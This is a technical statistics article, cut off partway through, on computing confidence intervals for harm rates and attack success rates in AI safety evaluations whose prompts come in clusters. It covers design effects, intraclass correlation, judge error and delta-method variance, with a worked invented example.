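# Confidence intervals for ratio safety metrics computed over clustered evaluation prompts

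## Ratio metrics, prompt clusters and what a confidence interval promises

In a safety evaluation, a language model responds to a set of test prompts, and a person or another model marks the harmful replies. Developers usually publish the result as a rate, such as harmful replies per conversation. This rate is one total divided by another, and both totals come from a limited set of prompts. Another set written to the same instructions would have produced a different rate. A confidence interval is a range around the published rate that shows how much it might have varied with a different set of prompts.

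Textbook formulas for the interval assume that every conversation is independent evidence. Safety prompts seldom meet this assumption, because their writers start from a modest number of templates, scenarios or seed requests and produce many variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will often refuse the rest. Prompts that share a source form a cluster. An analyst who ignores the clusters counts much of the same evidence several times and gets an interval that is too narrow, by a factor of three or more on some published benchmarks.

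### Ratios with a random denominator

Suppose an evaluation covers K clusters, and cluster i supplies xᵢ conversations with yᵢ harmful completions among them. The pooled ratio is

R = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_K) / (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K),

the total harm over the total number of conversations. (Averaging the clusters' own ratios with equal weights gives a different metric.)

Web companies meet the same structure when they test changes to a site. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) defines a "ratio metric" as one whose unit of analysis is smaller than the unit that the experimenter randomises. For click-through rate, the experimenter assigns each user to one of two versions of the site but measures clicks per page view, and the number of pages each user views is not fixed in advance. In a safety evaluation, the cluster corresponds to the user and the conversation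 to the page view.

If every cluster had exactly 20 conversations, the denominator would be 20K whichever templates were in the test, and R would be an ordinary average divided by a constant. In practice cluster sizes vary, because one template may yield ten usable variants and another fifty, and conversations drop out when a run crashes or the grader reaches no verdict. A new sample of templates would therefore change both the numerator and the denominator. These changes largely cancel in the ratio if harm rises in proportion to cluster size, but not if the biggest clusters also have the highest rate of harm per conversation. In that case, R can change considerably depending on whether one such cluster is in the sample.

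Some benchmarks keep the denominator nearly constant by design. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models fail to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals. Its attack success rate is the number of responses that violate a written safety standard divided by the number of responses evaluated. The team selected 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard, and replaced any transformed prompt that came out invalid. This steadies the denominator, but the responses are still clustered because the same seeds recur under different transformations, so a seed request that a model tends to answer can count against it many times.

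The denominator is more plainly random when only some cases qualify for it. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Alongside the overall attack success rate they computed one conditional on task completion:

cases in which the agent finished its task and the attack succeeded / cases in which the agent finished its task.

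The denominator counts only finished cases, meaning those with a full task score, so cases with no recorded score are excluded. All nine combinations of agent and model were tested on the same 155 cases, but the denominator ranged from 27 to 66, so it is itself a result of the experiment. The cases are also clustered. Jin and colleagues built the 155 cases from 47 original tasks, so a task that an agent cannot finish may remove several cases from the denominator at once.

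Measures of the grader itself behave in the same way. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) studies precision, the share of flagged texts that belong in the flagged category, and recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds. Even if a sample contains the same number of texts from every author, the number of flagged texts will differ between authors, and so will each author's contribution to the denominator of precision.

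A ratio also needs a numerator and a denominator in the same unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the published model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The card reports that the model's output was more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Counted by prompt, that is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur notes that in one flagged case about half of the sampled responses went wrong, so responses to a single prompt were neither identical nor fully independent.

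### The population behind the prompts

The meaning of a confidence interval depends on what the evaluator imagines repeating. If the prompts stay the same, the results vary only because the model's replies are random. The evaluator could also imagine drawing new prompts, as Miller (2024) does in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of similar questions and aims to estimate the model's average score over all of them. When questions come in groups, Miller treats the clusters as the units drawn and assumes that they, rather than the individual questions, are independent.

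NIST, the US standards agency, has since named the two targets in its *New Report* (2026). "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance over the wider set they resemble. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of questions, so two models can differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. Safety claims nearly always concern the wider set, since few users will enter the benchmark's exact prompts.

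The super-population is a convenient fiction, and it fits some test sets poorly. Maple and colleagues screened roughly 12,000 candidate prompts on 12 models, dropped those that had drawn fewer than two unsafe responses, and ranked the rest by how many models had answered safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 from the top 75 in each hazard category, favouring short and direct requests. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a random sample of each hazard. An interval computed from such seed prompts describes, at best, the variation among prompts that the same procedure would have picked. It does not account for the procedure favouring prompts of a particular difficulty.

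An ordinary confidence interval also does not account for grading errors. The automated judges in the same benchmark flagged 37.9% of the responses that humans had labeled safe and passed 16.4% of those that humans had labeled violating. Sampling more prompts would narrow the interval but would not reduce these error rates.

### Standard error, interval and coverage

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation across repeated samples. For n independent scores, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. When each score is yes or no and a proportion p are yes, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller's 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which the central limit theorem justifies when the sample contains many independent draws. With clustered prompts, the number of independent draws is the number of clusters,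 so an evaluation with thousands of conversations from a dozen templates has only a dozen independent draws.

The "95%" describes the procedure, and a particular interval either contains the true value or misses it. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value, and the nominal level, here 95%, is the share the method is supposed to reach. Nobody can compute coverage from a single dataset, because the true value is unknown, so statisticians measure it by simulation. Anglin, for example, created an artificial population with a fixed true recall, drew many samples from it, computed an interval from each and counted how many contained the true recall. If a nominal 95% interval has 80% coverage, it misses the true value one time in five instead of one time in twenty.

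An understated standard error lowers coverage quickly. If the true standard error is k times the one in the formula, a 95% interval extends only 1.96/k true standard errors to each side. Miller compared clustered standard errors with naive ones, using results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The naive interval therefore extends 0.64 true standard errors to each side, and its coverage is about 48%, assuming normality. On RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10, and the same calculation gives coverage of 92 or 93%. The effect of clustering thus varies widely between tests, and an analyst cannot predict it from the number of questions.

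### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Two quantities govern the damage. The first is how alike the members of a cluster are. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters).

At ρ = 0, knowing the template doesn't help predict how a conversation will end, while at ρ = 1, all conversations from the same template end the same way. The second quantity is m, the number of observations per cluster.

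The two combine in a short derivation. Give each observation variance v, so that any two observations in the same cluster have covariance ρv. The sum of the m observations in a cluster contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and its variance is

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the observations were independent, the variance would be mv. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under clustering divided by its variance under independence. Clustering multiplies the standard error, and therefore the width of the interval, by the square root of the design effect.

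In *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018) check the formula at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. When ρ = 0, clustering has no effect, and only the total number of observations affects the variance. When ρ = 1, the variance depends only on the number of clusters, so more observations from the same clusters do not reduce it.

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. A cluster of m observations contributes m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] to it, which approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ as m grows. At ρ = 0.1, a template contributes the equivalent of fewer than ten independent conversations, however many variants the evaluator generates. Adding new templates therefore keeps increasing the effective sample size even when more variants of existing templates would add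 little.

Values of ρ vary widely in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models that cite sources name individual people, reports ρ = 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 responses gave as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions generated from a set of rules, ρ among questions from the same rule averaged 0.896 across 30 models. With about 45 questions per rule, the benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Correcting for clustering widened the interval for an accuracy of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

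The table lists these alongside two worked examples from Kaur and two of Miller's tests. One of Miller's tests, MGSM, has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column follows from the design effect and the normal curve.

| Example | Observations per cluster (m) | ρ | Design effect | Interval should be wider by a factor of | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
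| Kaur, illustration | 10 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 84% |
| Kaur, illustration | 25 | 0.10 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Miller, MGSM | 10 | 0.28 (implied) | 3.5 | 1.9 | 70% |
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 | 0.258 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 58% |
| Miller, DROP | 16 on average | – | 9.3 | 3.05 | 48% |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | 45 on average | 0.896 | 40 | 6.3 | 24% |

None of the measured values comes from a test of harmful behaviour. *DiagnosticIQ* is probably the closest match to a template-based safety set, because its questions also come in batches from a common pattern, but its ρ may be unusually high. Developers could resolve this uncertainty by publishing their own measured values. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found that none reported the dependence among its observations and only one harm rate in all nine came with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

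The formula assumes clusters of equal size, which is a weakness. Anglin considers the average cluster size a reasonable substitute when sizes differ, but Deng and colleagues say the formula has "only limited practical value" because real clusters differ in size, average outcome and spread. Both positions are defensible. The formula is useful for planning an evaluation or judging how far to distrust someone else's interval, but an analyst who has the data for each cluster can estimate the variance directly and doesn't need it.

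### A running example

The invented dataset below has ten clusters, which one may picture as ten prompt templates.

| Cluster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmful completions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

The pooled ratio is R = 20/200 = 0.10, or one harmful completion for every ten conversations. A conversation has several turns, so it may contain several harmful completions. R is therefore an average count, not a probability, and could exceed 1 for a worse model. For this reason, the standard error formula for yes-or-no outcomes does not apply.

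An analyst who ignores the clusters would probably turn to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events that occur independently and at a constant rate. Its variance equals its mean, so an observed count of 20 has an estimated standard deviation of √20 = 4.47. Dividing by the 200 conversations gives a standard error of 0.022, and

0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.0224 = 0.056 to 0.144.

If no conversation had contained more than one harmful completion, the yes-or-no formula would have given 0.021. At low rates, the choice between the two models hardly matters. Their shared assumption of independence matters much more.

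The Poisson interval uses only the two totals, so it would still be 0.056 to 0.144 if every cluster had produced two harmful completions. In the actual data, cluster 10 has a quarter of the conversations and 70% of the harmful completions. At a constant rate of 0.10, we would expect 5 harmful completions in that cluster, but it has 14. A Poisson count with a mean of 5 reaches 14 or more in fewer than one in a thousand samples. A constant rate is therefore hard to believe, even allowing for the chance that any of the ten clusters could have stood out.

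The calculation also treats the 200 conversations as fixed. If the sample of templates had included another like cluster 1 instead of cluster 10, the numerator would have fallen from 20 to 6 and the denominator from 200 to 160. The ratio would then have been 0.0375, well below the lower limit of the interval.

The equal-size formula is of little use here. The average cluster has 20 conversations, but the average conversation belongs to a cluster of 29, because the large clusters contain most of the conversations. When sizes vary, the derivation above replaces m with this second average. At ρ = 0.1 the design effect would then be 3.8 instead of 2.9, and ten clusters are too few to estimate ρ precisely. The later methods use each cluster's totals, and we will apply them to these ten clusters to check the interval of 0.056 to 0.144.

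## Choosing the target ratio and the level of clustering

The ten clusters of the running example yield two different harm rates. Total harm divided by total conversations gives the pooled ratio, R = 0.10. An analyst could also compute each cluster's own ratio and average the ten results:

(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.28) / 10 = 0.058.

Both calculations are correct, but they estimate different quantities. The analyst therefore has to choose one before computing an interval.

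### Two ratios for two questions

The pooled ratio weights every conversation equally. It estimates the harm per conversation if users' conversations are spread over the templates in the same proportions as in the benchmark. The mean of cluster ratios weights every template equally, so it estimates the harm rate of a typical template. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) defines the first as the expected total for a cluster divided by its expected size, and the second as the expected value of a cluster's average.

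The gap between them has an exact formula:

R − mean of cluster ratios = covariance of cluster size and cluster ratio / average cluster size.

In the running example, dividing the covariance of 0.84 by the average size of 20 gives the gap of 0.042. If harm per conversation didn't depend on cluster size, the covariance would be zero and the two ratios would be equal. Medical statisticians call cluster size "informative" when outcomes depend on it. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, warn that a method designed for one of the two averages may then be biased for the other. A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, because the two averages converge to different values.

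The pooled ratio is the natural choice when larger clusters should count for more. For example, if an evaluator draws conversations at random from usage logs and groups them by topic, the larger topics are the ones users raise more often. In a constructed benchmark, cluster sizes often reflect only how many variants the developers happened to write. Suppose they had written 100 variants instead of 50 for template 10, and the model had failed at the same rate of 0.28. R would have been 34/250 = 0.136. With only 10 variants, it would have been 8.8/160 = 0.055. The model is the same in all three cases, and the mean of cluster ratios stays at 0.058.

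A developer who knows how common each kind of request is can improve on either ratio by weighting each cluster by its share of real use. If template 10 represented 1% of real use and the other nine represented equal shares of the rest, the weighted rate would be 0.036.

The mean of cluster ratios has a simple standard error because it is an ordinary average of ten independent numbers. Their standard deviation is 0.088, so the standard error is 0.088/√10 = 0.028 and the normal interval runs from 0.003 to 0.113. The normal multiplier of 1.96 is too small for ten clusters, so a proper interval would be somewhat wider. But this average gives a ratio based on 10 conversations as much weight as one based on 50. It is also undefined when a cluster's denominator is zero. For example, under the *SkillSafetyBench* metric that is conditional on task completion, a task the agent never finishes has no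 ratio, and leaving it out changes the population that the average describes.

### The level at which to cluster

Safety data usually have several levels. A model answers each prompt several times, the prompts come from templates, and the templates belong to hazard categories such as fraud or self-harm. Responses resemble each other at every level, so resemblance is not enough to decide where to cluster. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem in economics, where researchers cluster people by state but not by gender. For survey-like data, its answer depends on how researchers drew the sample. If they sampled only some of the clusters in a population, the standard error must allow for the clusters they did not sample.

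A practical way to choose the clustering level for a benchmark is to imagine another team rebuilding it from the same instructions. That team would write new templates and prompts, and the model would give new responses, but the hazard categories would stay the same. The template is the highest level that would change, so the analyst should cluster by template.

Clustering at that level also accounts for the levels below it. Suppose there are K templates with p prompts each and r responses per prompt. Write σ²_T for the variance between templates, σ²_P for the variance between prompts of the same template, and σ²_E for the variance between responses to the same prompt. The variance of the overall rate is

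σ²_T / K + σ²_P / (Kp) + σ²_E / (Kpr).

The average of a single template has variance σ²_T + σ²_P/p + σ²_E/(pr), and dividing this by K gives the same expression. The spread of the template averages therefore includes all three sources of variance, so an analyst doesn't need to estimate them separately.

The choice of level can matter a great deal. Take an invented evaluation with 10 templates, 20 prompts per template and 5 responses per prompt, in which 10% of responses are harmful. The variance of a single response is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Let 30% of it lie between templates, 20% between prompts and 50% between responses. The analyst would then expect these standard errors:

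| Unit treated as independent | Number of units | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1,000 | 0.009 |
| Prompt | 200 | 0.016 |
| Template | 10 | 0.053 |

Only the last is right if the templates are a sample.

Clustering at the highest level available, which some analysts do as a precaution, can also produce intervals that are far too wide. In a 2017 working-paper version, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million people in 100 equal groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They then sampled 1% of the people at random. In one sample, the standard error was 0.100 when clustered by group and 0.004 when unclustered. Over 10,000 samples, the unclustered intervals were accurate and the clustered ones were far too wide. The large differences between groups hardly moved the estimate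 because every sample contained all 100 groups in nearly the same proportions.

Hazard categories are usually strata, meaning fixed groups that each get their own sample. Suppose a benchmark has two equally weighted categories, and the model fails on 2% of prompts in one and 18% in the other. Clustering by category gives a standard error of 8 percentage points around the overall rate of 10%. But a rebuilt benchmark would contain the same two categories, so the gap between them would not make the overall rate vary. If category h has a fixed weight W_h and a harm rate R_h, the variance of the overall rate is the sum of W_h² × Var(R_h), with each Var(R_h) computed from the templates in that category. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats hazard categories as fixed and notes that sampled categories would add a further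 term, the variance between categories divided by the number of categories.

That further term belongs in the interval if a developer wants to claim that a model is safe for hazards in general. But nobody draws hazard categories at random from a list of all hazards, so even the wider interval would rest on a false assumption. It seems better to limit the claim to the categories tested.

Clustering levels can cross, as in the multilingual mathematics test MGSM, where every problem appears in every language. A new version of the test would presumably keep the languages and replace the problems, so Miller clusters by problem. A jailbreak benchmark that applies a fixed list of attacks to each seed request has the same structure, with the seed as the cluster. If its developers also regard the attacks as a sample of possible attacks, they need a variance estimate that allows for dependence both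 among prompts that share a seed and among prompts that share an attack.

### A good fit for the wrong reason

Choosing the level of clustering by checking which grouping makes the design-effect formula fit can mislead, and Qiu (2026) shows why in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu used the formula to predict how much a test score would vary when the questions came from fewer sources. One dataset, MATH-500, contains 500 mathematics problems with no record of shared sources. Qiu sorted them into 35 cells by subject and difficulty, then built many tests, each containing all the problems from 12 cells.

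Treating the cells as clusters gave an intraclass correlation of 0.40. The formula predicted that scores on these tests would have a standard deviation 3.14 times that of tests with a fixed mix of cells, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the ordinary intervals accordingly raised their coverage from 58% to 95%. But the scores varied because some tests happened to contain more hard problems than others, so these results are not the strong evidence of clustering they appear to be. When Qiu held the mix of subjects and difficulties fixed, ordinary intervals that ignored the cells had 99% coverage.

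The formula fits whenever some grouping explains the scores, whether or not the grouping reflects a shared source. It would also fit hazard categories in any benchmark where some hazards are harder to refuse than others. Qiu's remedy is to fix the composition first, then compute the intraclass correlation for whatever still varies under the intended design.

The correlation within clusters also varies widely between real sources of clustering. Qiu estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.74 for variants of the same template in GSM-Symbolic, which fills school mathematics templates with new details, and about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified. The GSM-Symbolic estimate supports the suspicion that variants of a safety template add little information, although it too comes from a test of ability rather than safety.

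### Prompt variation and sampling noise

A harm rate depends on which questions are drawn. It also depends on which answers are drawn, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first source of variation "data noise" and the second "prediction noise". The total variance is the sum of their variances.

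For yes-or-no outcomes the split is easy to write down. Let prompt i have its own probability pᵢ of a harmful response, and let P be the average of these probabilities. Then

P(1 − P) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term on the right is variation between prompts and the second is sampling noise. Two models that both fail 10% of the time can split their variance differently between these terms. If one always fails on a tenth of the prompts and never on the others, all of its variance, 0.09, lies between prompts. If the other has a 10% chance of failing on every prompt, all of its variance is sampling noise. Repeated answers to the same prompt add nothing to the estimate of the first model's failure rate, but for the second model they are as useful as answers to new prompts. An evaluator who collects only one response per prompt cannot tell the two models apart.

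Miller considers an intermediate case where the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between prompts is 1/12 and the sampling noise is 1/6. Sampling two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the variance of the score by a third, four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller also warns against removing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature zero, the model in this example would always give its more likely answer, which eliminates the sampling noise but triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4.

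Published error bars sometimes cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same prompts. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested whether models become less safe inside scientific agents, which give them tools and extra instructions. They ran the same 50 harmful chemistry requests three times and computed the standard error from the three success rates. When GPT-5.5 received the requests directly in an agent called STELLA, the success rate was 4.0% ± 0.0.

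Each run had therefore produced two harmful answers. Lee and colleagues also report that only 4% of the requests, or two, drew a harmful answer in any of the three runs, so the same two requests must have done so every time. The rate did not vary between runs, but a different set of 50 requests could easily have included none that worked, or five. Treating the requests as independent draws gives a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/49) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. Even this may be too small, because the requests may form clusters. The two examples that Lee and colleagues print both name a compound and ask how to make it more harmful.

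Three runs also give an imprecise estimate of the noise. GPT-5.2 in another agent, DrugAgent, had success rates of 50%, 30% and 26% on past-tense requests, which gives a standard error of 7.4 points. If the 150 responses were independent, sampling noise could account for at most √(0.353 × 0.647/150), or 3.9 points. The excess may well be due to chance, since this was the largest of 72 such standard errors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their standard errors describe only a fixed set of requests.

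Repeated runs help more when comparing two models on the same prompts than when estimating a single harm rate. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between prompts cancels in the difference. Wang found that sampling noise usually exceeded the remaining variation between questions in such comparisons, and was about twice as large on MATH-500. Reducing the standard error of a difference may therefore require more answers per prompt, while reducing that of a single harm rate usually requires more templates.

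### How much clustering widened published intervals

In Miller's three tests, clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. One 2026 paper found much larger factors, and another found factors close to the bottom of this range.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, had four models play strategic games. They ran 20 trials per model in each cell, where a cell is one combination of game, opponent's level and experimental condition. They computed Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that treats trials as independent, and compared them with intervals computed by resampling whole cells with replacement. The resampled intervals were wider by a median factor of 4.1 for individual models and by a factor of 7.6 for all models pooled. A factor of 4.1 implies a design effect of about 17, close to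 the maximum of 20 for cells of 20 trials, so the 20 trials in a cell gave little more information than one independent trial. Pooling puts 80 trials in each cell, which allows a larger factor.

Whether the wider intervals are appropriate depends on the target. Zhang and Sarkar chose the games, levels and conditions, and another run of the study would use the same ones. If the target is performance on those games, most of the differences between cells are differences between strata, so the wider intervals overstate the uncertainty. They make more sense as a rough allowance for games the study did not include.

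At the other extreme, *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) compared research proposals written by four models. Each of 200 sets of papers yielded six comparisons, one for each pair of models. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by only 11–27% and left the ranking unchanged in all 10,000 repetitions. The clusters are small, and the six comparisons in each involve different pairs of models, so they are less redundant than 20 trials of the same game.

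### What resampling clusters leaves out

Every method that calculates a confidence interval from the spread between clusters takes the grades as given. If one judge model graded all the responses with one set of instructions, the data contain no information about how another judge would have graded them.

Messing measured sources of variance in judges' verdicts for AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models graded 141 responses under five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures, with eight repetitions of each combination, producing 50,760 judgments. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Disagreement between judges about particular responses made up 43.9% of the total variance, while temperature and the wording of the instructions each contributed less than 5%. These percentages depend on the statistical model, and on a log-odds scale the judges' share was 87%.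 Messing estimates that relying on a single judge roughly doubles the variance of the result. Intervals that ignored these sources of variance had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for intervals that included them.

The small effect of wording applies only to the judge's instructions. Rewording the test prompts can have a much larger effect, and Messing cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. An evaluator who uses one phrasing throughout cannot detect this variation either.

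When a confidence interval omits a source of variation, such as the choice of judge, adding prompts lowers its coverage, because the interval narrows while the omitted variation stays the same. Suppose the choice of judge shifts the harm rate with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the standard error from prompts is 1 point. A 95% interval based on prompts alone then has about 62% coverage. With four times as many independent prompts, coverage falls to 37%.

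A judge can also err consistently in one direction. If the automated judges in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark made errors everywhere at the rates given earlier, a model with a true violation rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of about 40%, mostly because the judges flag so many safe responses. A narrow confidence interval around 40% would exclude the true rate.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

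Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of automated ones. In the simplest version, the analyst averages the automated verdicts on the responses without human labels, then adds the average difference (human minus automated) on the responses with them. Suppose an automated judge flags 12% of 10,000 responses without human labels. On another 500 responses, the judge flags 13% and humans flag 9.5%. The corrected rate is 12 + (9.5 − 13) = 8.5%. A refined version multiplies the automated verdicts by a weight λ, chosen from the data, so that an unreliable judge has little influence on the result.

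The original standard errors assume independent responses. Broska and Howes replace them with a version that first sums the errors within each cluster, which works even if humans have labelled only part of a cluster. They tested it on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese news broadcasts, where the target was the share of frames that showed the prime minister. Coverage was 25–54% with the method that ignored clusters and 93–95% with the new one in all but one setting. In that setting, humans labelled every frame in about 5% of the broadcasts, or some 113 clusters, and coverage was 88%. Few safety benchmarks have that many templates with human labels, and the method does not yet include a correction for small numbers of clusters.

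With 5% of frames labelled, concentrating the human labels in whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading them over all broadcasts. When the labels were spread out, adding automated verdicts reduced the error by at most 17% compared with using the human labels alone. Most of the remaining error came from which broadcasts were in the sample, and more automated verdicts on the same broadcasts cannot reduce that error.

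The method also requires evaluators to choose responses for labelling without regard to the judge's verdict. A safety team that sends only flagged responses to human reviewers never finds the harmful ones that the judge missed, so it would need to add a random sample of the rest and weight the labels to account for the different sampling rates. Finally, the method treats human labels as correct, so any reviewer errors remain in the corrected rate.

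## Delta-method linearisation

The Poisson interval for the running example, 0.056 to 0.144, assumes that all 200 conversations are independent. An interval that accounts for clustering requires the variance of R across repeated samples of templates. Because R is a ratio of two random totals, its variance has no simple exact formula. The delta method approximates R by a sum with one term per cluster, whose variance is easy to compute.

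### From a ratio to a sum of residuals

Dividing both totals by the number of clusters K turns R into ȳ/x̄, where ȳ is the mean number of harmful completions per cluster and x̄ is the mean number of conversations per cluster. The corresponding means over the whole population of templates are μ_y and μ_x, and the true pooled ratio is θ = μ_y/μ_x.

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curved function by its tangent. The function ȳ/x̄ has slope 1/μ_x in the direction of ȳ and −μ_y/μ_x² in the direction of x̄, so near the true means

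R − θ ≈ (ȳ − μ_y)/μ_x − θ(x̄ − μ_x)/μ_x.

Because μ_y = θμ_x, the constants cancel and leave

R − θ ≈ (ȳ − θx̄)/μ_x.

The numerator is an ordinary average of the K quantities yᵢ − θxᵢ. They are independent if the clusters are, and their mean is zero. The variance of R is therefore approximately

Var(y − θx) / (Kμ_x²).

The analyst doesn't know θ or μ_x and substitutes R and x̄. This gives each cluster a linearised residual,

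dᵢ = yᵢ − R·xᵢ,

which is the cluster's harmful completions minus the number expected at the overall rate. The residuals always sum to zero, so their sample variance is Σd²/(K − 1). With X for the total number of conversations, the estimate becomes

Var(R) ≈ [K/(K − 1)] · Σd²/X².

*Which Effect of Race?* (2026), a paper on causal inference, starts instead from an exact identity, which in the notation used here is R − θ = (ȳ − θx̄)/x̄. The only approximation is replacing the random x̄ in the denominator with the fixed μ_x.

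Replacing cluster 10 with a copy of cluster 1, as in the earlier thought experiment, shows how much this can matter. If the true ratio is 0.10, the swap lowers the sum of the residuals by 10. Dividing by the original 200 conversations predicts that the estimated ratio will fall by 0.05, to 0.05. But the new sample has only 160 conversations, so the estimate actually falls by 10/160 = 0.0625, to 0.0375. The approximation is accurate when the total number of conversations varies little from sample to sample, but here replacing a single template changes that total by a fifth.

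### The residuals in the running example

| Cluster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful completions, y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Expected at the overall rate, R·x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Residual, d | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 9 | 0 |
| d² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 81 | 94 |

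The variance is (10/9) × 94/200² = 0.00261, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.051. The normal interval is

0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.0511 = −0.0002 to 0.200.

The Poisson variance was 20/200² = 0.0005, so the design effect is 5.2 and the 200 conversations are equivalent to about 38 independent ones. The interval is 2.3 times as wide as the Poisson interval.

The lower limit falls below zero, which is impossible for a harm rate, because the normal interval is always symmetric around the estimate. *KBF* (2026), a method for auditing language-model APIs, computes the same standard error, treating each group of requests as one unit. It estimates a share, so it cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. Cutting our interval off at zero would remove the impossible values but would not make the interval more accurate.

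### Two variances and a covariance

Multiplying out the square in Var(y − Rx) shows where the uncertainty comes from. With s²_y and s²_x for the sample variances of harmful completions and conversations per cluster, and s_xy for their covariance,

Var(R) ≈ (s²_y − 2R·s_xy + R²·s²_x) / (K·x̄²).

In the running example, s²_y = 18.44, s_xy = 50 and s²_x = 200, so the bracket is 18.44 − 10 + 2 = 10.44. Dividing by 10 × 20² gives 0.00261 again.

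The first term measures how much the harm per cluster varies. The last term measures the uncertainty from not knowing how many conversations a new sample of templates would supply. The covariance term is subtracted because a large cluster usually adds to both the harm total and the conversation total.

Treating the denominator as fixed would keep only the first term and give a standard error of √(18.44/4,000) = 0.068, which is a third too large. It can also make the standard error too small. If every cluster had produced exactly two harmful completions, the first two terms would be zero, and so would the fixed-denominator standard error, although R would still depend on how many conversations each template supplied. The full formula would give 0.022, which by coincidence is the Poisson value. *Design-Based Inference under Deep Domain Stratification* (2026), which derives the same residual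 for percentages in an Indian education survey, warns that a fixed denominator hides the instability of estimates for small subgroups. A safety team has this problem when it breaks a harm rate down by hazard and language until each cell contains only a few templates.

A random denominator reduces the ratio's variance, in relative terms, when harm and size are sufficiently correlated. Ma, Milligan and colleagues (2021), in *Ratio estimators of intervention effects on event rates in cluster randomized trials*, show that the correlation must exceed half the ratio of size's relative spread to harm's, where relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the running example, this threshold is 0.16 and the correlation is 0.82.

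If all clusters had the same size, the second and third terms would be zero. Deng and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to keep cluster sizes similar where they can.

### The same formula from regression

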